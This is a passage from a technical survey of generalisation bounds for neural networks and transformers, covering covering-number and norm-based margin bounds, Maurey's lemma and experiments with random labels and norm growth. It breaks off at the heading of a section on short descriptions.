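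For functions of one input whose slope is at most 1, Ou and Bölcskei obtain the optimal rate n^(−2/3) without a logarithmic factor. The best earlier result for deep, fully connected networks had an extra factor of (log n)^6. They fix the width and let the depth L grow. Such networks approximate the target to within order L^(−2) using weights no larger than 1, and their entropy is of order L². The total squared error is of order L^(−4) + L²/n, and setting L = n^(1/6) balances the two terms.

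*Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that depth need not grow if the activation function is smooth. The theorem covers the sigmoid, tanh, and GELU and SiLU, two smoothed versions of ReLU that are common in language models. Fully connected networks of seven layers attain the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) log n for every β, without requiring any weights to be zero. Only the width and the weight limit B grow with n. For β = 2 and d = 4, the width is of order n^(1/4) and B is of order n². At n = 10,000 that would allow weights of about 10^8, ignoring constants. Rounding can still give a useful bound with weights this large because the bound depends on the logarithm of B.

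ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot do the same. Liu and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with one input and L layers, the approximation error for the worst β-smooth function falls no faster than W^(−(L−1)), up to logarithms, once β exceeds L − 1. A three-layer ReLU network is limited to about W^(−2) however smooth the target is. They give no corresponding lower bound on the error after learning. In their experiments with two-layer networks, the test error fell faster with n for tanh and GELU than for ReLU, but they acknowledge that differences in how well training worked may have contributed.

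### What must be bounded in an attention layer

Transformers contain an operation that the layer-by-layer argument has not yet covered. An attention head receives a sequence of vectors u_1, …, u_T, one for each token, and has three weight matrices, Q, K and V. For position i it computes a score s_j = (Qu_i)·(Ku_j) for every position j. The softmax function turns the scores into weights

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_T)),

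and the head outputs the weighted average a_1Vu_1 + … + a_TVu_T. In a causal transformer, only positions up to i take part.

Summing over T positions does not multiply the rounding error by T, because the softmax weights are positive and sum to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the vectors Vu_j. It is no longer than the longest of them, and if each moves by at most some amount, their average moves by no more than that. If no score changes by more than τ, each exponential and the softmax denominator change by a factor between e^(−τ) and e^τ. Each weight a_j then changes by a factor between e^(−2τ) and e^(2τ), and the changes in all T weights add up to at most e^(2τ) − 1. The proof in *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (2026) likewise compares two transformers with nearby parameters and uses the fact that each column of attention weights sums to 1.

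The remaining step is to bound the scores' sensitivity, which requires limits on the entries of Q, K and V and on the length of the token vectors. The token vectors matter more than in an ordinary layer because each score multiplies two of them. If their length can grow by a constant factor at every layer, the factor by which an error can grow also increases from layer to layer, and the argument gives a leading term of order WL² instead of WL. If the architecture keeps the vectors at a fixed length, the leading term is of order WL again.

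### Three results for transformers

Results from 2026 apply these ideas to quite different learning problems, and sequence length plays a different part in each.

Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, consider ordinary regression on a single vector x with d coordinates. The target satisfies a smoothness condition with β at most 1, which limits how fast it can change but does not require derivatives. Their transformer has two blocks, each with an attention layer and a small ReLU network. The first token holds the input, and the other tokens are used for computation. The positions represent fixed points c_1, c_2, … spread over the cube, and attention gives c_j a weight proportional to exp(−M‖x − c_j‖²) for some large M. The output is an average of the target's values at the points near x. Softmax can compute these weights because ‖x‖² appears in every score and cancels,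 leaving scores that are linear in x plus a constant. The sequence length and the number of parameters are both of order ε^(−d/β), and the weights grow only polynomially in 1/ε. The convergence rate is n^(−2β/(2β+d)) log n. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d.

In Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, the sequences may have any length, and n counts independent sequences. The transformer has a single attention block, with attention parameters of at most 1 and other parameters of at most W + 1. The metric entropy is of order W ln(W/ε) for all lengths at once, and with probability at least 1 − δ the squared prediction error is at most

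C[ (ln ln W / ln W)^(2β/(d+2)) + (W ln(CWn) + ln(2/δ))/n ],

where d is the dimension of a token, plus a term for imperfect training.

The entropy term is as small as in ordinary regression, but the approximation term falls extremely slowly because the target depends on the whole history of the sequence rather than a fixed number of inputs. With W = √n, the squared error is of order (ln ln n/ln n)^(2β/(d+2)). At this rate, even for β = d = 1, halving the error reached with a million sequences takes more than 10^26 sequences. Weihs and Schaeffer (2026), in *Generalization Bounds and Statistical Guarantees for Multi-Task and Multiple Operator Learning*, find a still slower rate, in terms of iterated logarithms, for networks whose inputs are functions.

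The theorem also assumes that every sequence samples a continuous path, so that neighbouring tokens become nearly equal as the sequence gets longer. It further assumes that small changes to that path change the target only slightly. Furuya and colleagues tested the first assumption on data and found some support for it in physical recordings such as weather measurements. In text, however, the largest jumps between word embeddings hardly shrank at finer scales, so the result has little direct relevance to language models.

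*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) starts from a model of text instead. The training data are n independent documents, and the task is to predict a document's last token from all the earlier ones. The probability of the next token depends on two unknown functions of the most recent tokens, one describing the language, which is the same for all documents, and one describing the context, which changes between documents. Both act on token embeddings of fixed dimension, and the context embeddings must be spread almost uniformly over a sphere.

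Some structure of this kind is necessary because a learner that only counts pairs of neighbouring tokens could not learn the context of a single document. In a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a given pair appears on average once in 900 million positions. The risk bound of Kong and colleagues combines an approximation error with a statistical term, and it depends on the vocabulary size, the number of documents and their length. Length matters because the transformer has to infer each new document's context function from that document alone, which is unrelated to covering. Kong and colleagues describe the model as a starting point for analysis. Its bounded functions cannot produce the near-zero probabilities that most tokens have in real text.

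### The assumption of a near-minimiser

The regression theorems apply to a network that minimises the training error over its class, or comes close, but none of them shows that training finds such a network. Ou and Bölcskei allow the average squared training error to exceed the minimum by ε², but assume an exact minimiser for simplicity when deriving the n^(−2/3) rate. Furuya and colleagues add twice the excess training error to their bound, and say they do not bound this excess for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, study transformers that learn a new regression task from examples in their input. Their bound also includes an optimisation term, and it reaches the optimal rate only if that term is small.

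## Covering a network through the norms of its weights

VC bounds and rounding bounds for neural networks grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, W, and depend little or not at all on the size of the weights. For classification with a margin, a bound can instead depend mainly on the size of the weights, and little or not at all on their number. Peter Bartlett proved this in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important…* (1996), and later work extended the idea to deep networks by covering whole layers at once.

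### Small weights and the fat-shattering dimension

Neural networks of the time often classified well after training on far fewer examples than they had weights, which the VC bounds could not explain. The VC dimension depends only on the sign of the output. Dividing all the output unit's incoming weights by 1,000 changes no sign, so limiting the size of these weights does not lower the VC dimension. It does lower the fat-shattering dimension, fat(γ), because shattering at scale γ requires outputs at least γ above or below each threshold, and small output weights limit how much the output can vary.

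Suppose the labels are −1 and 1, so that the margin of f on an example is y·f(x). Bartlett proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H has an expected classification error of at most

(share of training examples with margin below γ) + √( (2/n)(d ln(50en/d) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ)) ),

where d = fat(γ/16). The constants are large: with d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.28. But d can be finite when the VC dimension is infinite. For some distributions, a learner that uses only the proportion of training mistakes cannot improve on the VC bound by more than logarithmic factors. The theorem escapes this limit because it also counts correct answers with a small margin.

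Consider two-layer sigmoid networks with k inputs between −1 and 1 and any number of hidden units. Let S limit the total size of the weights into each unit. If the limit applies only to the output unit, fat(γ) is of order S²k/γ², up to logarithms. If it applies to every unit, fat(γ) is of order S⁶ ln(k)/γ⁴. For a fixed margin, the second term of the error bound is then of order

S³ √(ln(k)/n),

as Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, states. The number of hidden units does not appear. A unit with 784 inputs and weights of average size 0.01 has a total weight of about 8. With S = 8 the expression falls below 1 at about 1.7 million examples, leaving out constants and other logarithms.

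Doubling S in a two-layer network multiplies the required number of examples by 64. With L layers, the bound on the error grows as S to the power L(L + 1)/2, and the required number of examples grows as the square of that, so doubling S in a three-layer network multiplies the number by 4,096. Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and for early stopping, which ends training before the weights grow large.

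### Maurey's lemma

The covering bound does not depend on the number of hidden units because a few of them can approximate the combined output of all of them. An output unit with total absolute weight S computes S times a weighted average of the hidden outputs, some with their signs reversed. A lemma of Bernard Maurey shows that any weighted average of many vectors can be approximated by an unweighted average of a few of them.

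Let u be a weighted average of N vectors, each of length at most c. For every k, there are k of these vectors, possibly with repetitions, whose plain average lies within c/√k of u.

To prove this, we draw k vectors independently, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight. Each draw has expected value u and an expected squared distance from u of at most c². Averaging the k independent draws divides the expected squared distance by k. At least one outcome has a squared distance no greater than the expected one, so some average of k vectors has a squared distance from u of at most c²/k.

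There are at most N^k ways to draw k vectors from N, so the logarithm of the number of averages is at most k ln N. For example, every weighted average of 10,000 vectors of length 1 is within 0.1 of the average of some 100 vectors drawn from them. The logarithm of the number of these 100-vector averages is at most 100 × ln(10,000), or about 921, although a weighted average has 10,000 weights.

### Covering one layer

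Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky apply the lemma to a whole weight matrix. Take a ReLU network without biases, and let A be the weight matrix of one layer, with one row for each unit. Let h be the largest number of values that enter or leave any layer. The argument uses two norms:

- The spectral norm, s, is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.
- The (2,1)-norm, b, is the sum of the lengths of the rows of A.

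If a layer has 100 units and each row has length 0.2, then b is 20. The spectral norm is 0.2 if the rows are at right angles to one another, and 2 if they all point in the same direction.

Suppose the vectors that enter the layer have length at most 1, and let c_i be the root mean square of their i-th coordinate over the sample. The squares of the c_i add up to at most 1. A matrix whose only non-zero weight is ±1/c_i, on the connection from input i to unit j, has an output with a root mean square of 1 over the sample. The output of A is a combination of the outputs of such matrices, and the coefficient for the connection from i to j has size |A_ji|c_i.

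By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the coefficients for unit j add up to at most the length of its row. Over all units they add up to at most b. The output of the layer is therefore b times a weighted average of at most 2h² simple outputs, where the 2 allows for both signs. (If the coefficients add up to less than b, pairs of opposite outputs make up the difference and cancel.) By Maurey's lemma, k sampled connections give an error of at most b/√k. Setting k to b²/ε² bounds the metric entropy of the layer by

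(b²/ε²) ln(2h²),

apart from rounding k up. If the incoming vectors have length up to c, then cb replaces b.

For b = 20, h = 784 and ε = 0.5, the cover samples 1,600 connections and the entropy is about 22,400, whereas a layer from 784 inputs to 100 units has 78,400 weights. This saving disappears at finer scales, because halving ε quadruples the entropy, while rounding needs only one more binary digit per weight.

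### Passing the cover through the layers

Let s_i and b_i limit the two norms of the matrix A_i in layer i. Let z be the values that a network passes from layer i − 1 to layer i on the sample, and let ẑ be the values for the nearest centre built so far. We cover the possible values of A_iẑ to within ε_i, and call the nearest centre Â_iẑ. By the triangle inequality,

‖A_iz − Â_iẑ‖ ≤ ‖A_i(z − ẑ)‖ + ‖A_iẑ − Â_iẑ‖ ≤ s_i‖z − ẑ‖ + ε_i.

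ReLU does not increase the distance, because its slope is at most 1. Later layers multiply the error ε_i by at most s_(i+1) · … · s_L, and the final error is at most the sum of ε_i · s_(i+1) · … · s_L over all layers i.

Each centre for the earlier layers needs its own cover of the next layer, so the numbers of centres multiply and the entropies add. Vectors of length 1 enter layer i with length at most s_1 · … · s_(i−1), so that layer contributes an entropy of

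(s_1 · … · s_(i−1) · b_i/ε_i)² ln(2h²).

This length limit requires the centres to satisfy the spectral-norm limits, but sampled matrices may not. Replacing an external cover with an internal one doubles the radius ε, so keeping the original radius multiplies the entropy bound by 4. The published theorem omits this factor, which affects the constants but not the rate.

### Balancing the errors

Suppose layer i causes a share α_i of the final error ε, where the shares add up to 1. Then ε_i is α_iε/(s_(i+1) · … · s_L), and the entropy of the layer becomes

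(s_1 · … · s_L)² · (b_i/s_i)² ln(2h²)/(α_i²ε²).

The sum over layers is smallest when α_i is proportional to (b_i/s_i)^(2/3). Yang (2019), in *ECE543 Project Paper*, explains that a layer with a large ratio b_i/s_i needs a large cover at fine resolution, so it should receive a larger share of the error. If three layers have ratios of 1, 1 and 1,000, dividing the error evenly makes the entropy about 8.5 times as large as the best division does.

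With the best division, the network's outputs satisfy Theorem 3.3 of Bartlett and colleagues:

ln N_2(ε) ≤ R² ln(2h²)/ε²,

where the spectral complexity R is

R = s_1 · … · s_L · ( Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

(R alone denotes this number, while R(f) still denotes the expected error.) The product limits how much the network can stretch a vector. The other factor reflects how hard the matrices are to cover, and it equals L^(3/2) · b/s if all L layers have the same ratio b/s.

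### The margin bound

Dudley's chaining inequality and the ramp loss turn this entropy into the margin bound. For inputs of length at most 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

expected classification error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( R ln(h)/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

The symbol Õ hides constants and further logarithms. R is the spectral complexity of the trained network, so the norms don't need limits fixed in advance. To allow this, the proof divides all possible values of the norms into countably many ranges and gives each range a share of δ.

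The ratio R/γ does not depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight in one layer of a ReLU network doubles the outputs, the margins and R. A bound based on weight size alone would get worse, even though the classifier would be the same.

The (2,1)-norm can also measure the distance of each A_i from a reference matrix chosen before seeing the data, since shifting every matrix by the same amount does not change the size of a cover. Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. Ledent, Alves and Lei mention the initial weights as another choice, which gives a smaller bound when the weights change little during training.

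### A three-layer example

Suppose a network has three layers, each with spectral norm 2 and (2,1)-norm 20. Its inputs have length 1, its largest width is h = 784, and the margin is γ = 1. The product of the spectral norms is 8. The ratio of the (2,1)-norm to the spectral norm, b_i/s_i, is 10 in each layer, so the other factor is 3^(3/2) × 10, or about 52, and R is about 416. Ignoring constant factors, R ln(784)/√n falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 7.7 million examples.

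The constants greatly affect how many examples it takes to bring the main term below 1. With norm limits fixed in advance, the explicit form of that term is 72R ln(2h) ln(n)/(γ√n), which falls below 1 at about 48 trillion examples. Stopping the chaining integral at its best point and keeping ln(2h²) under its square root reduces this to about 120 billion.

Rounding gives a much better bound here. A network of shape 784-100-100-10 can have these norms, and a spectral norm of 2 means no weight exceeds 2. With the same ramp loss, the rounding bound falls below 1 at about 1.2 million examples. If we widen the hidden layers without changing the norms, the rounding bound grows with the number of weights while R stays the same. The norm-based bound becomes smaller than the rounding bound at a hidden width of about 100,000.

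### What the lower bounds leave open

Bartlett and colleagues prove that the bound must depend on the product of spectral norms. They use the class of ReLU networks with one output for which this product is at most r. A network can compute a linear function w·x by calculating w·x and −w·x in the first layer, passing their positive parts through the middle layers, and subtracting the second from the first at the output. The spectral norms are √2 times the length of w in the first layer, 1 in each middle layer and √2 in the output layer, so their product is twice the length of w. The class therefore contains every linear function with w of length up to r/2, and for inputs of length 1 its Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times r/√n.

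In the example this accounts for the factor of 8 in R but not for the remaining factor of 52. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) shows that limiting spectral norms alone does not remove the dependence on width, because the complexity of such a class can be at least of order r√(h/n). The bound must therefore include another norm, but neither result shows that the (2,1)-norm is the right one or that its factor has the right size.

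### Frobenius norms and depth

Golowich and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a matrix. Let F_i be an upper bound on this norm in layer i. In 2015, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues bounded the Rademacher complexity by removing one layer at a time. Each removal uses a contraction lemma that multiplies the bound by 2, so the final bound is of order 2^L · F_1 · … · F_L/√n. It does not depend on the width, but it grows exponentially with depth even if every F_i is 1.

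The improvement comes from removing the layers inside an exponential. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality bounds the average of a maximum by 1/λ times the logarithm of the average of its exponential, after multiplying the maximum by λ. The factors of 2 now collect inside the logarithm, where they contribute only (L ln 2)/λ. Choosing the best λ gives

Rad(H) ≤ (√(2L ln 2) + 1) · F_1 · … · F_L/√n

for inputs of length at most 1. At 50 layers, the leading factor is about 9.3, while 2^50 is about 10^15.

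The same method applies to Bartlett's limit S on the total weight into each unit and gives a bound of order S^L √((L + ln k)/n), so the exponent of S grows only linearly with depth.

No single norm is best for all networks. Yang compares Bartlett's total-weight norm with the spectral norm. If all h units of a layer copy the same input, each has total weight 1, but the layer's spectral norm is √h. If one unit adds up h inputs, its total weight is h and the spectral norm is again √h. When each norm is multiplied across ten such layers of width 100, either product can be 10^10 times the other.

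Golowich and colleagues also remove the explicit dependence on depth. Suppose the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ. Then some layer has a ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm of at most (F_1 · … · F_L/Γ)^(1/L), which approaches 1 as L grows. The two norms are equal only for matrices of rank 1, so this layer nearly reduces its input to a single number. Everything after it is then close to a function of one variable, however many layers compute it. The resulting bound is of order

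F_1 · … · F_L · √(ln(F_1 · … · F_L/Γ)) / n^(1/4),

up to logarithms. The slower rate in n makes it useful only for extremely deep networks. If the logarithm is 1 and n is a million, it improves on the √(L/n) rate only above about 1,000 layers, ignoring constants. It also requires the product of norms to stay bounded as layers are added, which Golowich and colleagues call "quite restrictive in practice".

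Golowich and colleagues also note that spectral complexity grows at least like L^(3/2) when the product of spectral norms is fixed, because b_i/s_i is never below 1. Yang objects that if one moves the product inside the sum, no explicit L^(3/2) appears. But this leaves the value of R unchanged, so Golowich and colleagues are right for a fixed product.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that does not depend on network size and uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer, with spectral norms for the rest. It builds on a result for a one-layer class in which the number of examples needed grows like 2^(B²/ε²), where B limits the norm of the weights. At B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^30 examples, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. A matching lower bound shows that the exponential growth is unavoidable for this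 class.

### Weight matrices of nearly low rank

A product of Frobenius norms can still grow exponentially with depth. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, give the example of weight matrices with rank r and spectral norm 1 whose nonzero singular values are all equal. Each has a Frobenius norm of √r, so the number of training examples the bound requires grows like r^L for L layers. With ten layers of rank 10, this is 10^10.

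Their own bounds use all the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … of a matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, σ_1, is the spectral norm, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank. The Schatten p quasi-norm is the p-th root of Σσ_j^p. At p = 2 it is the Frobenius norm, and as p approaches 0 the sum approaches the rank.

Weight decay gives some reason to expect small rank in trained networks. In a deep network without activation functions, the layers multiply into a single matrix. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces this matrix is L · Σσ_j^(2/L), where L is the number of layers and the σ_j are the matrix's singular values, so weight decay acts as a penalty on this quantity. With ten layers, it is 10 for a matrix with one nonzero singular value of 1, and about 17.4 for a matrix with two of 1/2. Ledent and colleagues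 cite similar results for some networks with activation functions.

Their proof splits each weight matrix in two. The part with large singular values has low rank and therefore few free parameters, so a parameter count covers it. The rest has a small Frobenius norm, so a norm-based cover is enough. For width h, the number of examples needed for a given gap is, up to logarithms, proportional to

L · Σ (s_1 · … · s_L)^(2p/(p+2)) · ( Σ_j (σ_j/σ_1)^p )^(2/(p+2)) · h^(1+p/(p+2)),

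where the outer sum runs over the layers. As p approaches 0, the product of spectral norms disappears and the expression becomes L²rh for matrices of rank r. Counting all the weights gives a rate of LW, or about L²h². With L = 10, h = 1,000 and r = 10, these are 1 million and 100 million. Each layer can have its own p, chosen after training, but the width has returned as an explicit factor.

### Transformers and sequence length

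In 2022, Edelman and colleagues extended the norm-based method to transformers, using (2,1)-norms. An attention layer combines many tokens, so their cover has to be accurate at every token of every sequence. For n sequences of T tokens, the cover has to approximate nT vectors, and the entropy contains log(nT).

Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, remove the dependence on T by covering the matrix itself instead of its outputs on the sample. One of their covers uses the (1,1)-norm, the sum of the sizes of all the weights in a matrix. If this is at most b, Maurey's lemma approximates the matrix to within ε in Frobenius norm from b²/ε² sampled entries. The spectral norm of the error is no larger, so the output error is at most ε for every input of length 1, whether or not it occurs in the sample. The entropy of an h-by-h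 layer is at most

(b²/ε²) ln(2h² + 1),

with neither n nor T. As with rounding, the attention layer's averaging over a long sequence does not increase the error. The bound also applies to training by masked-word prediction, in which the model fills in words hidden from a text.

Changing the norm can increase the entropy bound by more than removing the logarithm reduces it. If each unit spreads its weight evenly over 784 inputs, the (1,1)-norm is 28 times the (2,1)-norm, and the entropy bound is 784 times as large. The logarithm removed, ln(nT), is only about 21 for a million sequences of 1,000 tokens. The new bound is therefore most useful when most weights are close to zero.

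Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, also use (1,1)-norms to avoid dependence on sequence length, but they bound the excess error over the best function in the class and aim for a faster rate in n. They replace Rademacher complexity with offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty for large functions:

E[ max over g of (1/n) Σ (s_i g(x_i) − βg(x_i)²) ].

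For N functions this is at most ln N/(2βn). The bound follows from multiplying the sum by 2β and taking its exponential. The penalty cancels the growth due to the random signs, so the average exponential for each function is at most 1. For infinite classes, Li and colleagues obtain a bound of order ln N_∞(ε)/n + ε.

This is close to 1/n if the entropy grows only like ln(1/ε), as it does when one counts parameters or uses matrix ranks. But with the norm-based entropy b²/ε², the best choice of ε gives n^(−1/3), which is slower than the 1/√n from chaining. Non-convexity can also rule out the fast rate, as it does for some distributions under squared loss.

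Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, address depth instead. In earlier transformer bounds, an error can grow by a factor C in each layer, which gives a factor of C^L over L layers. They extend the low-rank method of Ledent and colleagues to transformers, and after training they choose a separate p for each query-key, value and feed-forward matrix. The table gives their comparison of the bounds when p is the same for every matrix and the spectral norms are of constant order. All three bounds on the gap decrease as 1/√n, up to logarithms.

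| Bound | Measure of each matrix | Depth factor | Width factor | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | (2,1)-norm | C^L · L^(3/2) | none explicit | logarithmic |
| Trauger and Tewari | (1,1)-norm | C^L · L^(3/2) | none explicit | none |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | (Σσ_j^p)^(1/(p+2)) | C^(Lp/(p+2)) · L^((2p+2)/(p+2)) | h^((p+1)/(p+2)) | logarithmic |

With 12 layers and C = 2, the factor C^L is 4,096. It falls to 16 at p = 1 and to 1 at p = 0, where the measure of each matrix is the square root of its rank. But a factor of √h appears at p = 0, and the logarithm of the sequence length returns because the covering argument that removed it does not work for singular values.

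## What the bounds give for trained networks

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. The 784-100-100-1 network has one input for each pixel and could learn to tell odd digits from even ones. The upper bound of 3.86 million on its VC dimension is about 64 times the number of images. The two-sample bound depends on the number of possible labellings of 2n = 120,000 points, and a VC dimension that large would allow all 2^120,000 of them. The bound on the generalisation gap is then √(16 ln 2), or about 3.3, but the gap can never exceed 1.

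Actual performance is far better than the bounds guarantee. Bartlett and colleagues remark that many methods reach a test error of roughly 1% on MNIST. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) calls the VC bound useless for over-parameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples.

The figure of 3.86 million is an upper limit, so the network's true capacity could be much smaller. Training might also never have used that capacity, since the lower-bound constructions set the weights by hand. Experiments on somewhat larger networks tested both possibilities.

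### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same architectures with the same settings twice, once on real data and once on a copy in which every label was random. One dataset was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The table gives their results without weight decay or random cropping. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

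| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of Gaussian noise, and did so faster than they fitted real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, the Inception V3 network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily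 towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference between training on true and random labels. Weight decay raised the test accuracy of the small Inception network from 85.75% to only 86.03%, while random cropping raised it to 89.31%. Inception V3 still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels with its regularisers on. AlexNet was an exception because it failed to converge on random labels with weight decay.

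Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k parameters can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs with k coordinates each. They project the inputs onto a direction that gives each a different value, sort them by this value, and choose the biases of n hidden units so that only the first unit is active on the first input, only the first two on the second, and so on. The output weights can then be set in order, each to fit one more label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For CIFAR10, with 3,072 values per image, this takes 103,072 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

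A bound based on counting labellings depends only on the architecture, the inputs and n, so it has the same value for true and random labels. The small Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points on random labels, so the bound must be at least that large for true labels too, where the gap is about 14 points. A tighter estimate of the VC dimension would not change this. Bartlett and colleagues write that such an analysis cannot distinguish the network's class from the set of all possible functions.

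The same holds for the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, which measures how well the class fits random signs. Zhang and colleagues report that their observations also hold for two-class problems. If the class perfectly fits one draw of 50,000 random signs, McDiarmid's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the complexity is at least 0.989, where the maximum is 1.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the class that training effectively searches were simple, the gap between training and expected error would be small, so random labels, which force a high expected error, would also produce a high training error. In the experiments, networks trained on random labels had almost no training error. Zhao adds that this result is consistent with deep networks generalising, but that an informative bound needs more than the architecture, such as margins, norms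 or compression.

### Margins and norms on AlexNet

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether their spectral complexity, R, reflects this distinction. They trained a version of AlexNet without regularisation, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, and changed only the data.

On CIFAR10, the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, and it was larger for random labels. The ordinary Euclidean norm of the weights did not track the gap. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth because the margins grew as well.

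The distributions of unnormalised margins were similar for true and random labels, so margins alone were not informative either. Once Bartlett and colleagues divided each margin by R and a factor for the size of the inputs, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller than those for true labels, which gives a larger bound. The normalised margins were largest for MNIST with its true labels. MNIST with random labels was about as hard as CIFAR10 with random labels, and random images were harder still. Weight decay had no visible effect on the margins, consistent with its small effect on test error.

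The measure thus changes with the labels, which no count of labellings can do. But the evidence consists of curves and distributions, and Bartlett and colleagues rescaled the norm curves before comparing them with the gap, so a quantity that follows the gap closely can still be thousands of times too large. The ranking is also imperfect, since CIFAR100, a similar collection of small images in 100 classes, came out as hard as CIFAR10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR100, but the true CIFAR100 labels, unlike random ones, contain something to learn.

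### Norms that grow with the sample

A useful bound should also shrink as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST with fully connected networks of five layers and width 1,024. They trained on one example per update (a batch size of 1) and stopped once the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10. The fixed stopping rule makes runs on different sample sizes comparable.

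The test error fell as n^(−0.43). Over the same runs, the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Norm-based bounds have both quantities in the numerator and only √n in the denominator, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a related one by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the test error by a factor of 2.7 and increases the two bounds by a factor of at least 4.7.

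Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the bounds' growth with the training set size n could be avoided. Using larger values of the margin γ did not remove it. Measuring distance from a better reference point than the initial weights did not help either, because networks trained from the same initial weights on two independent samples also ended further apart as n grew. The distance from initialisation also grew with n under squared loss. The bounds' dependence on n improved with larger batches. The growth therefore occurs only in some training settings, but a bound on the generalisation gap should work in those settings too.

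Bounds that count parameters do shrink as n grows. Nagarajan and Kolter quote one of order Lh/√n for ReLU networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 21 for L = 5, h = 1,024 and all 60,000 MNIST images, and it falls below 1 at about 26 million images. Norm-based bounds were meant to replace Lh with a smaller factor, but in these experiments that factor depends on n. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some settings no bound based on uniform convergence can succeed.

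### Comparisons across many measures

A correlation found on one architecture may not hold when other settings change. In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues published a comparison of more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied settings such as width, depth and learning rate, and checked whether each measure ranked the networks by their generalisation gap. Measures based on the product of spectral norms often ranked them in the wrong order. The best measures were based on how far the weights can move before the training error rises. These findings limit what one can infer from the AlexNet results, which compared different labels under the same training settings, but do not contradict them.

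Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues then judged the measures by their worst performance over such changes instead of their average performance, and none did better than chance. Ebtekar and colleagues count the study by Jiang and colleagues among the "meaningful negative results" on whether uniform convergence explains practical networks, and list several of the compression bounds described below among the positive indications.

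Rankings do not account for the size of a bound. In *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022) compare bounds by the number of examples each needs before it stops being vacuous. By this measure, covering bounds that depend on the size of the weights can do worse than the older VC bounds for sigmoid networks, because the weights determine how much each layer can magnify an error.

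Their own bound applies to a network with a little Gaussian noise added between its layers. The noise blurs differences that a later layer could otherwise magnify without limit. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 10^(−240) was enough to improve on the other bounds. Such a small amount can help because the standard deviation enters the bound only through a logarithm. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding this noise to a number of ordinary size doesn't change the number, so the network's accuracy stays the same. Much of the earlier bounds' size therefore came from the method of proof rather than from how the networks behave.

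### Counting short descriptions

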